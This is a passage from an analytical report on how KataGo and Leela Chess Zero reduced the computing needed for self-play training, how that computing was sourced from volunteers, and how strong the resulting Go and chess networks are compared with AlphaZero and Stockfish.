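KataGo varies the number of playouts within a game. In the 19-day private run that Wu describes, a quarter of the moves got a full search, initially of 600 playouts, and the rest got a short search of 100, for an average of 225 per move. After two days Wu began raising these numbers to 1,000 and 200, an average of 400. Only positions with a full search went into the training data, so the run's 4.2 million games yielded 241 million training positions, or 57 per game. AlphaZero recorded every position.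 Rows (recorded positions) are therefore a better measure of KataGo's data than games.

The number of games played can be a misleading measure of computing power, as KataGo's private and public training runs show. The private run used about 27 V100s on average and produced 221,000 games a day. In the public run, 62 people contributed during one week in November 2026 and produced about 58,000 games a day. The volunteers were running far larger networks, and the private run had spent its first week on small ones, which play much faster, so these figures don't mean that the volunteers had a quarter of the computing power.

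Games also differ in what the network can learn from them. The nearly random games of the first day take little compute, and the network learns little of lasting use from them. Two runs of 44 million games each can therefore differ in both the compute they used and how much their networks learned.

### Blocks times channels squared

To compare runs with different networks, Wu estimates that the computation needed for one network evaluation is proportional to b × c², where b is the number of blocks and c is the number of channels. The channels are the numbers the network uses to describe each point of the board, and each block in turn revises this description.

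The c² term arises because a block computes c new numbers for each point, and each new number combines all c numbers at that point with all c numbers at each of the eight neighbouring points. That takes 9 × c² multiplications per point, and most blocks in these networks do this twice. A Go board has 361 points, so one evaluation by a network with b blocks takes about 18 × 361 × b × c² multiplications. The factors 18 and 361 are the same for all these networks, so they drop out of the comparison.

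The private run used four sizes of network in turn. Wu started with a small one, trained the next size up on the same games, and switched once the larger network had caught up.

| Network (blocks × channels) | b × c² | Cost relative to 20 × 256 | Multiplications per Go position | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 55,296 | 0.04 | 0.36 billion | start |
| 10 × 128 | 163,840 | 0.125 | 1.1 billion | day 0.75 |
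| 15 × 192 | 552,960 | 0.42 | 3.6 billion | day 1.75 |
| 20 × 256 | 1,310,720 | 1 | 8.5 billion | day 7.5 |

One evaluation by the largest network takes as much computation as 24 by the smallest. The number of playouts per move also grew, from an average of 225 at the start to 400 at the end. If one evaluation by the largest network counts as one unit, a move took about 9.5 units at the start (225 playouts at about 0.04 each) and 400 at the end. A move late in the run therefore took about 42 times as much computation as one on the first day.

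Wu compared KataGo with Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, without knowing anyone's hardware, by adding up the computation used for all the evaluations in each run. This gives the only available estimate of the total computing Leela Zero's volunteers contributed. Wu finds that KataGo was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. KataGo's private run took 1.4 GPU-years on V100s, so Leela Zero's volunteers would have needed roughly 14 V100-years to reach similar strength. ELF OpenGo needed 74 V100-years. If this is right, the volunteers used considerably less computing than Facebook, although they took years and Facebook took two weeks.

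The slow pace is part of the explanation. Wu points out that a run spread over several years loses less efficiency to delay and parallel work than one that takes two weeks. Most games come from a recent network when a few thousand are in progress, but with 64,000 in progress, many are several versions old by the time they arrive.

The comparison of Leela Zero with ELF OpenGo is weak for several reasons. Wu calls the measure crude and the figures for Leela Zero's computing highly approximate. Some of Leela Zero's games were no longer online, so Wu filled the gaps by interpolation. Leela Zero also trained on games that its engine played using ELF's early networks, so it benefited from Facebook's computing, which Wu did not count. Bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's run, which biases the comparison against it. The strength ratings come from games with equal numbers of playouts, which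 favours Leela Zero's final network because each playout by its 40 blocks takes about twice as much computing as one by ELF's 20.

The measure counts the computation used to play the games but leaves out the computation used to update the network, though the latter was small in all these runs. It also treats every multiplication as equally fast, although a GPU wastes part of its capacity on a small network unless it has enough positions to evaluate together. Wu subtracted 20% from ELF's total to approximate the savings from looking up positions the program had already evaluated. Wu also counted KataGo's games on smaller boards as if they had used the full board, which overstates the computation KataGo used.

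The formula b × c² hardly works for current networks. KataGo's strongest network in November 2026 is a transformer with 11 blocks and 768 channels, so by the formula it should need about five times as much compute as the 20 × 256 network. But the formula was not designed for transformer blocks, which let every point of the board draw on every other point, not just its neighbours. Comparing this network with the older ones requires timing them on the same GPU.

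### Who supplies the computing

According to KataGo's published statistics, the 1,520 contributors to its public run had uploaded 106 million training games, containing 5.4 billion rows of data, by 16 November 2026. Of the 62 who contributed in the preceding week, 31 did so on the last day.

A few people supply most of the data. During that week, one contributor produced 38% of all rows, the top five produced 73%, and the top 15 produced 92%. The other 47 produced the rest. The distribution is less uneven over the whole run, because different people were active at different times, but the top five contributors have still supplied 34% of the rows and the top 15 have supplied 63%. Those 15 have supplied about 227 million rows each on average, compared with about 1.3 million for each of the other 1,505.

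These percentages count accounts. One person can have several, and a club or company can share one, so the number of independent contributors could be smaller or larger than the number of accounts. The statistics also don't show what hardware is used, but the largest contributor that week produced 22,000 games a day, which almost certainly requires many GPUs. Most of KataGo's computing therefore doesn't come from the typical volunteer with a gaming PC.

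The pace of the run therefore depends on a handful of people. If the week's largest contributor stopped, output would fall by 38%, and the same amount of training would take about 1.6 times as long. Contributors of this size can be expected to leave, since only 4 of the 15 largest of all time were among the 15 most active that week. So far newcomers have replaced those who left, and the week's 408,000 games were about 19% above the run's weekly average of 341,000. The number of rows was 37% above average, even though today's networks are bigger than those of 2020.

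Volunteers did not supply all the computing behind the current networks either. The public run started from the last network of a later private run, which Wu had finished in June 2020 on about 46 GPUs. In March 2026 KataGo added a network that an outside researcher had trained mostly on KataGo's public games, with support from the company ZhiziGo. In April it began using a larger network from the same source for self-play and said it would add the extra games used to train that network to its archive. Each of these contributions saved the volunteers work that is not included in their totals.

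Lc0's site also lists its active contributors, but a comparable snapshot from 2026 would be a poor guide to its usual capacity because of that year's server problems.

### Money and electricity

Nobody has published a reliable figure for what these runs cost. DeepMind gave the number of TPUs and the hours, but Google used its first-generation TPUs only in its own data centres, so they never had a market price. Multiplying ELF OpenGo's GPU-years by a cloud provider's hourly rate would give the price a customer pays, which can be far above what the owner of a data centre spends. Many volunteers would own their graphics cards anyway, so their extra cost is mostly electricity.

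Electricity use is easier to bound. A device that draws 100 watts all year uses 876 kilowatt-hours. For every 100 watts that each V100 drew, ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years therefore took about 65,000 kilowatt-hours, and KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years about 1,200. Cooling and the rest of each server add to both figures. The volunteer projects don't record how many GPUs took part, how long each one ran or how much power it drew, so the same calculation can't be done for them. Volunteers have no data centre to cool, but they don't necessarily use less energy, because an old gaming card can need much more electricity per game than a modern one. The statistics count games from both in the same way.

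## How better training methods reduced the computing needed

KataGo's main run of 2019 needed about one fiftieth of the computing that Facebook used for ELF OpenGo, and its final network was slightly stronger. Both programs learned Go from self-play on the same model of GPU. KataGo saved computing by searching less on most moves and learning more from each game. Much of this approach carries over to other games and other hardware.

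### KataGo's 2019 run

The run lasted 19 days and used at most 28 V100 GPUs. Wu used 16 of them to play games for the first two days and 24 after that. Two others played gating matches, and one or two trained networks. The table gives the strength that each of the run's four network sizes reached.

| Network (blocks × channels) | Last day in use | Games by then | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo | Wu's rough description |
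|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | −1276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 × 256 | 19 | 4.2 million | +76 | superhuman |

KataGo was stronger than any human after 7.5 days of training. The rest of the run used more than 60% of the self-play GPU time and added about 400 Elo.

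Wu then ran three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF OpenGo's final network. KataGo won 239 games when each side had 1,600 playouts per move, and 246 and 254 in the two matches with equal thinking time. These scores correspond to leads of 69 to 96 Elo, each with a margin of error of about 36.

ELF used 74 GPU-years, 53 times KataGo's 1.4, and Wu's measure based on network evaluations gives about the same factor. The estimate of a tenfold saving against Leela Zero is much rougher because that project's records have gaps. These comparisons count only KataGo's main run. According to KataGo's own history, an earlier run in February 2019 used up to 35 V100s for seven days, or at most about 0.7 GPU-years, and there were also smaller experiments.

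Jane Street, the sponsor that the project thanks by name, was Wu's employer. This was one of KataGo's private runs, and no volunteers took part. The comparison with ELF is therefore between two centralised runs, and the difference comes from methods and software. The comparison with Leela Zero also reflects the difference between centralised and volunteer computing. Wu counted only the evaluations behind Leela Zero's games, not the work lost when volunteers closed the program or a new network arrived, so the real difference in GPU time may have been more than tenfold.

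Central control also made it easier to find good methods. Wu could stop a run, change anything and start again from random weights. His main run overtook the February run after three and a half days. To restart like this, Leela Zero's organisers would have had to ask hundreds of volunteers to install a new program and give up months of progress.

### Quick searches for most moves

A finished game yields many positions for training the policy but only one result for training the value, so many quick games, even slightly worse ones, would be best for the value. Training the policy needs deep searches, because after a shallow search the share of playouts each move receives hardly differs from the policy that guided the search, and the network has little to learn from it. Wu cites an informal test by a member of the Leela Zero community in which the best number of playouts for policy training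 was not far from AlphaZero's 800. Any fixed number of playouts is therefore poorly suited to one of the two outputs.

KataGo mixes full and quick searches, which Wu calls playout cap randomisation, to get both deep searches for policy training and many games for value training. At the start of the run, it used 600 playouts on the quarter of moves it recorded and 100 on the rest, an average of 225 per move. The table shows what a hypothetical 1.2 billion playouts would produce if every game lasted 200 moves.

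| Playouts per move | Games | Positions recorded | Playouts behind each recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 on every move | 10,000 | 2.0 million | 600 |
| 600 on a quarter, 100 on the rest | 26,700 | 1.3 million | 600 |
| 225 on every move | 26,700 | 5.3 million | 225 |

Compared with using 600 playouts on every move, KataGo's method produces about 2.7 times as many game results for the same computing, but two thirds as many policy examples, each still from a 600-playout search. The quick searches also omit the random noise that AlphaZero adds for variety, so their moves, which are not recorded for training, are as strong as 100 playouts allow.

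Wu tested fixed settings of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts, and all of them learned more slowly than KataGo's mixture. The settings of 200 and 250 are the most informative because they used about as much computing per game as the mixture. They produced about as many games and several times as many recorded positions, but still did worse. This supports the view that the policy learns more from a few deep searches than from many shallow ones.

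### Trying unlikely moves without learning them

AlphaZero adds noise to the policy so that the search sometimes tries moves that the network gives a low probability. Wu noticed that this often fails even when the move is good, because its first evaluation may be poor and the search then drops it before finding the follow-up that makes it work.

KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every move that has received at least one. The minimum is the square root of 2 × P × N, where P is the move's policy including noise and N is the number of playouts so far. For a move with a policy of 0.02, the minimum is about 2.4 after 150 playouts and 4.9 after 600. Quadrupling the playouts doubles the minimum, so forced playouts become a smaller share of the total as the search grows.

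Most of these moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to play them, because its training target is the share of playouts each move received. Before recording the position, KataGo removes the forced playouts that the ordinary selection rule would not have chosen, and drops a move completely if only one playout is left. If the search has found a move to be good, its playouts stay, because the ordinary rule would have chosen them anyway. Wu regards separating the search's exploration from the training target as the main advance, because the amount of exploration that suits one need not suit the other.

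### Information from the whole board

AlphaZero and KataGo's 2019 networks were convolutional. Each convolutional layer combines a point only with its immediate neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo added global pooling to two or three blocks of each network. These blocks calculate the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board and feed the results back to every point.

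Global information is clearly useful in Go because of the ko rule, which bars a player from immediately retaking a stone if that would repeat the previous position. The player must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat that the opponent has to answer, and can then retake the stone. The right move in one corner can therefore depend on which threats exist in another. Wu expects global information to help in games without such rules too, because strong players simplify the position when they are ahead and complicate it when they are behind.

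### More to learn from every game

KataGo's network also predicts things that it never uses to choose a move. One is the opponent's reply, which it learns to predict from the search on the next turn. This prediction is meant to help the network learn more general features of the position from a limited number of games. Wu gave it 15% of the weight of the ordinary policy in the loss function.

At the end of a game, every point of the board belongs to one player or to both, and the difference in points decides the winner. The network also learns to predict this ownership and the score. If Black loses because the network misjudged one corner, the network can learn from the result only that something was wrong. With the ownership record, training can make the largest corrections at the points the network got wrong. Wu concludes more generally that if an outcome is made up of smaller outcomes,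 it helps to predict those too.

Ownership is only known if the game is played to the end, so KataGo never resigns in self-play. When one side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns in a row, it reduces the number of playouts and records fewer positions. According to Wu, this takes only slightly more computing than resigning and avoids the mistakes of resigning too early.

KataGo also gives its network some Go knowledge as input, which AlphaZero deliberately avoided. The inputs include each group's number of liberties (the empty points next to it, which it needs to avoid capture), stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner passes forever. A ladder is a forced chase that can run across the whole board. A simple program can work it out exactly, while a network needs many examples to learn it.

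### What each technique contributed

Wu measured each technique's contribution by repeating the first two days of training without it. The full version reached 1,329 Elo on this experiment's scale. The last column below shows how many times longer a run without each technique took to reach the same strength as the full version.

| Technique removed | Elo after about two days | Elo lost | Factor in training time |
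|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomisation | 1,242 | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 1,276 | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 176 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 74 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 1,139 | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 161 | 1.55 |

The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The factors for the four techniques that need no knowledge of Go multiply to about 3.6, and those for the other two multiply to about 2.6.

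Wu thinks the combined factor of 9.1 is too low because the test runs were short. Global pooling, forced playouts and predicting the opponent's reply made little difference at first, and their effect was still growing when the two-day runs ended. Multiplying the factors is also accurate only if the techniques work independently. If two of them have partly the same effect, removing one makes little difference because the other compensates, and the product is too low. If they depend on each other, the product is too high. A run without any of the six would show which is true, but Wu did not have the resources for more extensive tests.

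Other differences from ELF must explain the rest of the factor of 50. One is starting with small networks, whose effect Wu's test runs could not measure because they all did the same. Going by the game counts in the first table, the 2019 games would have needed about 1.6 times as much computing if the largest network had played all of them. ELF also used 1,600 playouts on every move, far more than any setting Wu tried. Wu attributes some of the remainder to infrastructure and implementation.

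### Getting more from the same games

KataGo's next and last private run started from random play in December 2019. On the same 28 GPUs, it overtook the earlier 2019 run's 19-day result in 12 to 14 days. The project estimates that the new run learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently because of further changes to training. After about five months, it ended more than 700 Elo stronger than the earlier run.

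Some of that strength came at the end of the run and took few extra games. The 40-block network gained about 230 Elo in the last 12 days, when Wu lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate speeds up learning but keeps the weights jumping around a good solution, and lowering it lets them settle. The KataGo project attributes the gain mainly to the lower rate, although Wu was also experimenting with outside data at the time. Networks from the middle of a run are therefore weaker than their training games would allow. The volunteer run has released such networks too. In March 2023, the project warned that a new network might not yet be at full strength because its learning rate was still far higher than the others'.

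Small networks also improve when they learn from a larger network's games. The 10-block network of 2020 was rated −280 Elo when it stopped playing training games. Further training on the games of its larger successors raised it to 300 Elo. A volunteer project can do this extra training on its central machines and give people with weak computers a better program.

The outside researcher whose network KataGo added in March 2026 had used a new optimiser, the rule that turns the calculated corrections into changes to the weights. KataGo then added the optimiser Muon to its own training code. According to its release notes of May 2026, Muon "trains a lot faster than all prior optimizers in this repo", but the notes give no figure. Muon evens out the corrections to each layer so that a few large ones do not dominate. Changing the optimiser requires no new client and no action by volunteers.

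### From convolutions to transformers

Distant squares matter even more in chess than in Go, because a bishop or rook can act across the whole board in one move. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress*, a report on the developers' work between 2021 and 2024, the project's older networks often failed to recognise ideas that depended on distant squares, such as several pieces lined up on one file. These networks were convolutional, so information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1, in the opposite corner.

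A chess transformer treats the 64 squares as separate items. In every layer, an operation called attention calculates how much each square should influence every other. Attention alone doesn't account for where the squares are, so the designer has to add this information. The usual methods in language models favour items that are close together, but on a chessboard a knight's move or an open diagonal is a better guide than closeness to which squares are connected.

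Lc0's developers first gave the network a separate learned number for every pair of squares, which made it play as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed. They then added a small component called smolgen that recalculates these numbers for every position, so pawns that block a diagonal can weaken the link between its ends. This had the same effect as another 50% increase in size and reduced the network's speed by 10%. The developers later found that most of the network's attention patterns matched the moves of particular pieces, which it had learned from games alone.

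| Lc0 network | Date | Weights (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Policy Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolutional) | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 (transformer) | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2, with smolgen | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

Policy Elo is the strength of the network when it plays the move it rates highest, without search. BT1 matched the best convolutional network with less than half the arithmetic. BT3 was 179 Elo stronger than that network, with a third of the arithmetic.

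In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) tested how much the treatment of positions matters by training three networks, each with six million weights, that differed only in this respect. The simplest version predicted the search's preferred move in 57.4% of test positions and the most flexible one in 59.3%. This gain was larger than the roughly 1.5 percentage points that come from doubling a network of this size. Playing without search, this small network was stronger than AlphaZero's network and used an eighth of the arithmetic.

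Monroe and Chalmers trained on stored self-play games from an earlier run instead of generating new ones. The run was probably Lc0's own, since Monroe develops Lc0's networks and the run used a transformer about the size of BT3. For their largest network they had 500 million games from mid-2023 to mid-2024, or about 1.4 million a day. Those games contained about 100 billion positions, and their eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs trained on about 15 billion of them. Games were the scarce resource in AlphaZero's chess run, but here the volunteers' games supplied more positions than the training machine could use. Neighbouring positions are very similar, though, so skipping about 85% of them loses less than 85% of the useful information.

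KataGo adopted transformers later. Attention takes more computation in Go than in chess, because a Go board's 361 points form about 130,000 pairs, compared with 4,096 in chess. KataGo's networks also had global pooling, which provides some of the same information. The project first improved its convolutional design, and in January 2023 it released an 18-block network that was about as strong as its old 60-block ones and faster to run. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers. The project described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

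*Transformers are here*, an announcement by the commercial Go analysis service AI Sensei, supports the claim about efficiency. The company switched its servers to the strongest transformer, kept the number of playouts the same, and reported much stronger analysis at essentially the same speed. It sells this analysis, so it is not neutral, but it would have noticed a large rise in its own computing costs. In September the developers reported that the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

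### Chess on eight gaming cards

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) describes training a chess network from random weights in 2.5 days on a rented computer with eight RTX 4070 SUPER cards, which Nvidia sells for gaming PCs. The rental cost $43.20. The machine played 3.25 million games, or 1.3 million a day, about five times the daily average of all Lc0's volunteers in 2018. It could play that many partly because the network was small, with 6.3 million weights, and because each search had only 300 to 600 playouts.

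The network reached 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 playouts per move, which Braun estimates take under five seconds. These ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed and very small search. In the match behind the top rating, Stockfish examined 200,000 positions per move, which would take the 2016 version that AlphaZero faced about three milliseconds. Braun puts the network roughly 400 Elo below the top of the published scale for Stockfish 13, so it is far weaker than today's strongest chess programs. The $43.20 also excludes the experiments that led to the final settings.

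Braun adopted several of KataGo's ideas, including starting with small networks, global pooling, forced playouts with pruning, and predicting the next move's policy. Playout cap randomisation did not work as well. With a quarter of the moves at 600 playouts and the rest at 150, the quick searches took 43% of the search effort and produced no main training positions. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are easier to predict, so the extra games were less useful. Braun instead gave every recorded move the same number of playouts, a judgement made during development without a full comparison of two otherwise identical runs.

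Graph search did not carry over from Go to chess either. It lets the program share analysis between different move orders that reach the same position, and KataGo's *Releases* describe it as a stronger form of search for Go. In chess, two identical-looking boards can differ in castling rights or how often the position has occurred. When Braun required an exact match, sharing avoided less than 0.2% of the network evaluations and made the program about 8% slower.

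Attempts to save computing can also damage the training data. In an earlier design, Braun shortened the searches in long endgames and left those positions out of training. The network failed to learn how to finish won games, and up to 32% of games reached the maximum length without a result. The program had to label these games with its own shallow estimates, which made the next networks worse. Braun fixed this by restoring full endgame searches and making several other changes.

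Braun also tested transformers but kept a convolutional network. The best transformer predicted stored positions slightly better, but it ran at 36% of the speed of the reference convolutional network. In Braun's tests, doubling the playouts gained about 81 Elo, so a network that slow would have to be about 120 Elo stronger at equal playouts to break even. Lc0's results are consistent with this because they are based on counts of arithmetic operations and mostly concern much larger networks. An operation can take longer in one type of network than in another, and convolution software has had years of tuning.

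### Why the gap in hardware remains

A company with its own cluster can use all of these methods too. If KataGo's 2019 run could be divided perfectly among 5,000 V100s, it would take about two and a half hours. In practice it would take longer, because with 32 games on each GPU, 160,000 games (about 4% of the run) would be in progress at once, and many would come from outdated networks. A company would more likely use its extra hardware for larger networks and deeper searches.

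Braun's run was also short of hardware at the end. Nine further hours of training added only 3 Elo. Braun expects larger gains from a bigger network, deeper searches, more new games or a larger store of past games, but most of these need more computing.

Some savings are easier to get in a centralised run, because all the machines are the same. Braun changed the network's structure so that most of its arithmetic could use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster, and ran it with TensorRT, Nvidia's fast evaluation software. Evaluation was 1.86 times as fast with TensorRT as with the standard software, and 8-bit numbers added another 14 to 39%, depending on the network. KataGo's volunteers have many kinds of graphics card. According to KataGo, the version that works on almost all of them, including those not made by Nvidia, may be somewhat slower.

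Better methods have also reduced what volunteers are needed for. Wu reports that several people have used KataGo's code to train a network from scratch to strong amateur level on a single GPU within days. In 2019, a sponsor with 28 GPUs could reach superhuman strength in about a week. Volunteers are still useful beyond that level, where further gains take many more games by larger networks. KataGo's public run has so far produced 22 times as many recorded positions as the entire 2019 run.

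## How strong and how robust the volunteer-trained models are

As far as outsiders can tell, slow training has not produced weaker models. Lc0 had probably caught up with AlphaZero by early 2019, about a year after its run began, and its networks have improved a lot since. But Lc0 is still slightly weaker than Stockfish, and in early 2026 its developers could not improve their best network further through self-play. More surprisingly, a good amateur who knows a particular trick can beat the Go programs.

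### Substitutes for AlphaZero

Nobody outside DeepMind can play against AlphaZero, because the company never released its weights. DeepMind has published match results, a selection of games and, since 2024, scores on a set of chess puzzles. The match results are hard to use for comparing AlphaZero with other programs. In their *Science* article, Silver and colleagues report 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against the 2016 version of Stockfish. That is a lead of about 52 Elo, but it applies only to the computers and thinking times of that match. Anyone can check how often another network chooses the same moves as AlphaZero in the published games, but a network that chooses different moves could be stronger or weaker.

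The usual substitutes for AlphaZero are networks from two Lc0 training runs, T30 and T40. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* describes T30 as having AlphaZero's architecture and solving about as many puzzles. *Contra grandmaster level chess without search* (2024), a critique of DeepMind's later chess work, treats T30 and T40 as the Lc0 networks closest to AlphaZero in strength.

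Lc0's early tournament record fits this. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is an online tournament that runs chess programs on its own computers, and its main event ends in a 100-game Superfinal between the two best. Leela Chess Zero lists Lc0's results by season. In Season 12, in spring 2018, Lc0 had to run without a GPU and lost 25 of its 28 games in the lowest division, drawing two and winning one by forfeit. The next season it had two gaming graphics cards and won that division. A T30 network reached the Season 14 Superfinal and lost to Stockfish 50.5 to 49.5. In May 2019, a T40 network won the Season 15 Superfinal 53.5 to 46.5.

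By then, Stockfish's developers had spent more than two years improving on the version that AlphaZero beat. Lc0 was therefore probably at least as strong as AlphaZero, but their Elo leads over Stockfish can't be compared directly because the matches differed in hardware, openings and thinking time.

### Strength without search

The comparison is cleaner when the programs don't search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They tested it and AlphaZero's network on the same puzzles and rated both on the same scale.

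A network playing without search can either play the move its policy rates highest, which takes one evaluation, or evaluate the position after every legal move and choose the one that is worst for the opponent, which takes about 20 evaluations in a typical position. Monroe and Chalmers played 1,000 games between their own networks and DeepMind's transformer, and used the transformer's published rating to fix the rating scale. Their largest network has 243 million weights and learned from stored self-play games.

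| Network | Way of choosing a move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy | 1,620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero | value | 1,853 | 82.1% |
| DeepMind's transformer | value | 2,299 | 93.5% |
| Monroe and Chalmers' largest | policy | 2,347 | 93.5% |
| Monroe and Chalmers' largest | value | 2,385 | 97.6% |

Monroe and Chalmers' network is 532 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's when both choose moves by value, which predicts a score of about 95%. The two networks never played each other, so this figure relies on DeepMind's transformer as a common opponent. Monroe and Chalmers' network is also several years newer and much larger, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether AlphaZero's training was better or worse than the volunteers'. If the stored games came from Lc0, as seems likely, the comparison does show that a far stronger network can be trained on volunteers' games.

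To compare their networks with DeepMind's transformer, Lc0's developers tested their own on 1,000 difficult puzzles from the chess site Lichess, rated 2,200 to 2,800. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. They read the scores for DeepMind's networks off a chart in DeepMind's paper. The developers report that their latest networks were significantly stronger than the transformer. The BT4 network solved more puzzles with its policy than the transformer did by evaluating every move.

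The project compared its own networks, using a testing tool that a community member had written but not yet released. A sample of 1,000 puzzles leaves a margin of error of up to about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. Monroe, an Lc0 developer, co-wrote the other comparison, so neither comparison is fully independent. Their results agree, though, and Monroe and Chalmers used DeepMind's puzzles and opening positions.

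The table and later text of Lc0's report put BT4 270 Elo ahead of T78, the best convolutional network, though the introduction gives the lead as "nearly 300 elo". *Contra grandmaster level chess without search* puts BT4 547 Elo ahead of T40 and 628 ahead of T30. Such leads shrink in real games, because search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes.

### Lc0 against Stockfish

Stockfish has won every TCEC Superfinal since Season 18 in 2020. It met Lc0 in every final from Season 23 to Season 28. The results below are from Chessdom, which organises the tournament.

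| Season | Dates | Lc0 network | Stockfish wins | Draws | Lc0 wins | Lc0's points | Stockfish's lead (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Aug–Nov 2022 | T78 | 27 | 63 | 10 | 41.5 | 60 |
| 24 | Feb–Apr 2023 | BT2 | 20 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 14 |
| 25 | Aug–Oct 2023 | BT3 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 48 | 14 |
| 26 | May–Jun 2024 | BT4 | 31 | 52 | 17 | 43 | 49 |
| 27 | Oct 2024–Jan 2025 | BT4 | 35 | 47 | 18 | 41.5 | 60 |
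| 28 | Jun–Sep 2025 | BT4 | 36 | 43 | 21 | 42.5 | 53 |

Each final has a margin of error of 40 to 50 Elo, so the results of Seasons 24 and 25 are compatible with equal strength. Over all 600 games, Lc0 scored 44%, a deficit of about 41 Elo, which is too large to be due to chance.

The openings in these matches favour one side, because the programs would otherwise draw nearly every game. Each program plays every opening once as White and once as Black, and wins the pair if it scores more than one point from the two games. Lc0's developers report that it won only 2 pairs and lost 19 in Season 23, but won 5 and lost 9 in each of the next two seasons. They concluded in 2024 that transformers had closed much of the gap to Stockfish, but the gap was about as wide in Season 27 as in Season 23.

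According to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a blog that followed the match, Lc0 lost game 43 because it ran out of time while shuffling its pieces in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. A draw would have given Lc0 43 points instead of 42.5 and reduced Stockfish's lead from 53 to 49 Elo.

Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Lc0 needs GPUs, so there is no neutral way to make a match between them fair. According to Leela Chess Zero, Lc0 had two A100 data-centre cards in TCEC Seasons 22 to 26. Since Season 28 it has had eight RTX 5090 gaming cards, while Stockfish may use up to 512 processor threads, according to TCEC rules quoted in the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026). One participant in another thread, *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, put the price of the eight cards at about €20,000 and thought Stockfish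 could match their performance on a single desktop processor.

Stefan Pohl, who tests chess programs independently, also thinks that TCEC's conditions suit Lc0, because it benefits more than Stockfish from fast hardware and long thinking times. Pohl runs Lc0 on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, and gives Stockfish half as much time as Lc0. On the hardware most volunteers own, Lc0 would therefore probably trail Stockfish by more than the Superfinals suggest.

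More hardware has not helped Lc0 catch up with Stockfish. Using versions of the same network, Lc0 scored 43 points with two A100s in Season 26 and 42.5 with eight RTX 5090s in Season 28. Stockfish improved in the meantime. Its developers trained version 19 on positions that an Lc0 network had evaluated, and they claim a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, nearly as much as Lc0's whole deficit. Lc0 has to improve at about the same rate to keep its place.

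Lc0 missed the final of TCEC Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that in the Premier Division, which decides the finalists, Stockfish scored 35 points from 56 games, Reckless 34 and Lc0 31. Reckless, which had first entered TCEC less than two years earlier, then lost the Superfinal to Stockfish by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

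Third place doesn't prove that Lc0 had become weaker than Reckless. Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, noted that Lc0 had scored 50% against Stockfish in the Premier Division. Another forum member, Uri Blass, replied that the division had too few games to be meaningful, since each pair of programs met only eight times, and that Lc0 had done better in its own Superfinals than Reckless. Reckless's 41 points were only half a point below Lc0's worst result since Season 23. Lc0 had also come close to missing the Season 28 final, qualifying by one point after winning its last game against the newcomer Integral, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*.

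Lc0 has done better in some of TCEC's shorter events. It won the Cup, a knockout tournament, in January 2023 and two Swiss-system tournaments in 2024. Using a newer network called BT6, it lost the November 2026 Cup final to Stockfish by 5 wins to 4, with 15 draws. Those 24 games are too few to tell whether BT6 has narrowed the gap with Stockfish.

### The plateau in Lc0's self-play

By April 2026, BT4 had been Lc0's main tournament network for about two years. The developers had tried training it further on new self-play games, and in some experiments they reset and retrained part of the network. According to the status report that Jung reposted, all the attempts "ended up just reaching previous strength".

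The report doesn't explain why, and the developers don't blame the interruptions to training since January. Their rewritten training software reached the old strength, which suggests that it had no serious faults.

Other evidence is mixed on how much self-play still adds. Leela Chess Zero compared two networks of the same design, T2 and T80, and found that reinforcement learning (the cycle of playing games and learning from them) had considerably improved T80's policy on the hardest puzzles. But Monroe and Chalmers saw no loss of quality in early experiments with stored games. If stored games are as useful as fresh ones, reinforcement learning can help only when the new games are better than the old. BT4's games may not have been enough of an improvement, but the developers have not published a test of this.

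The developers mostly plan to change what the network learns. Besides new inputs and outputs, they were considering starting self-play games from a collection of blunders. If the changes that would get Lc0 off its plateau need a new client, the difficulty of updating clients is part of what keeps it there.

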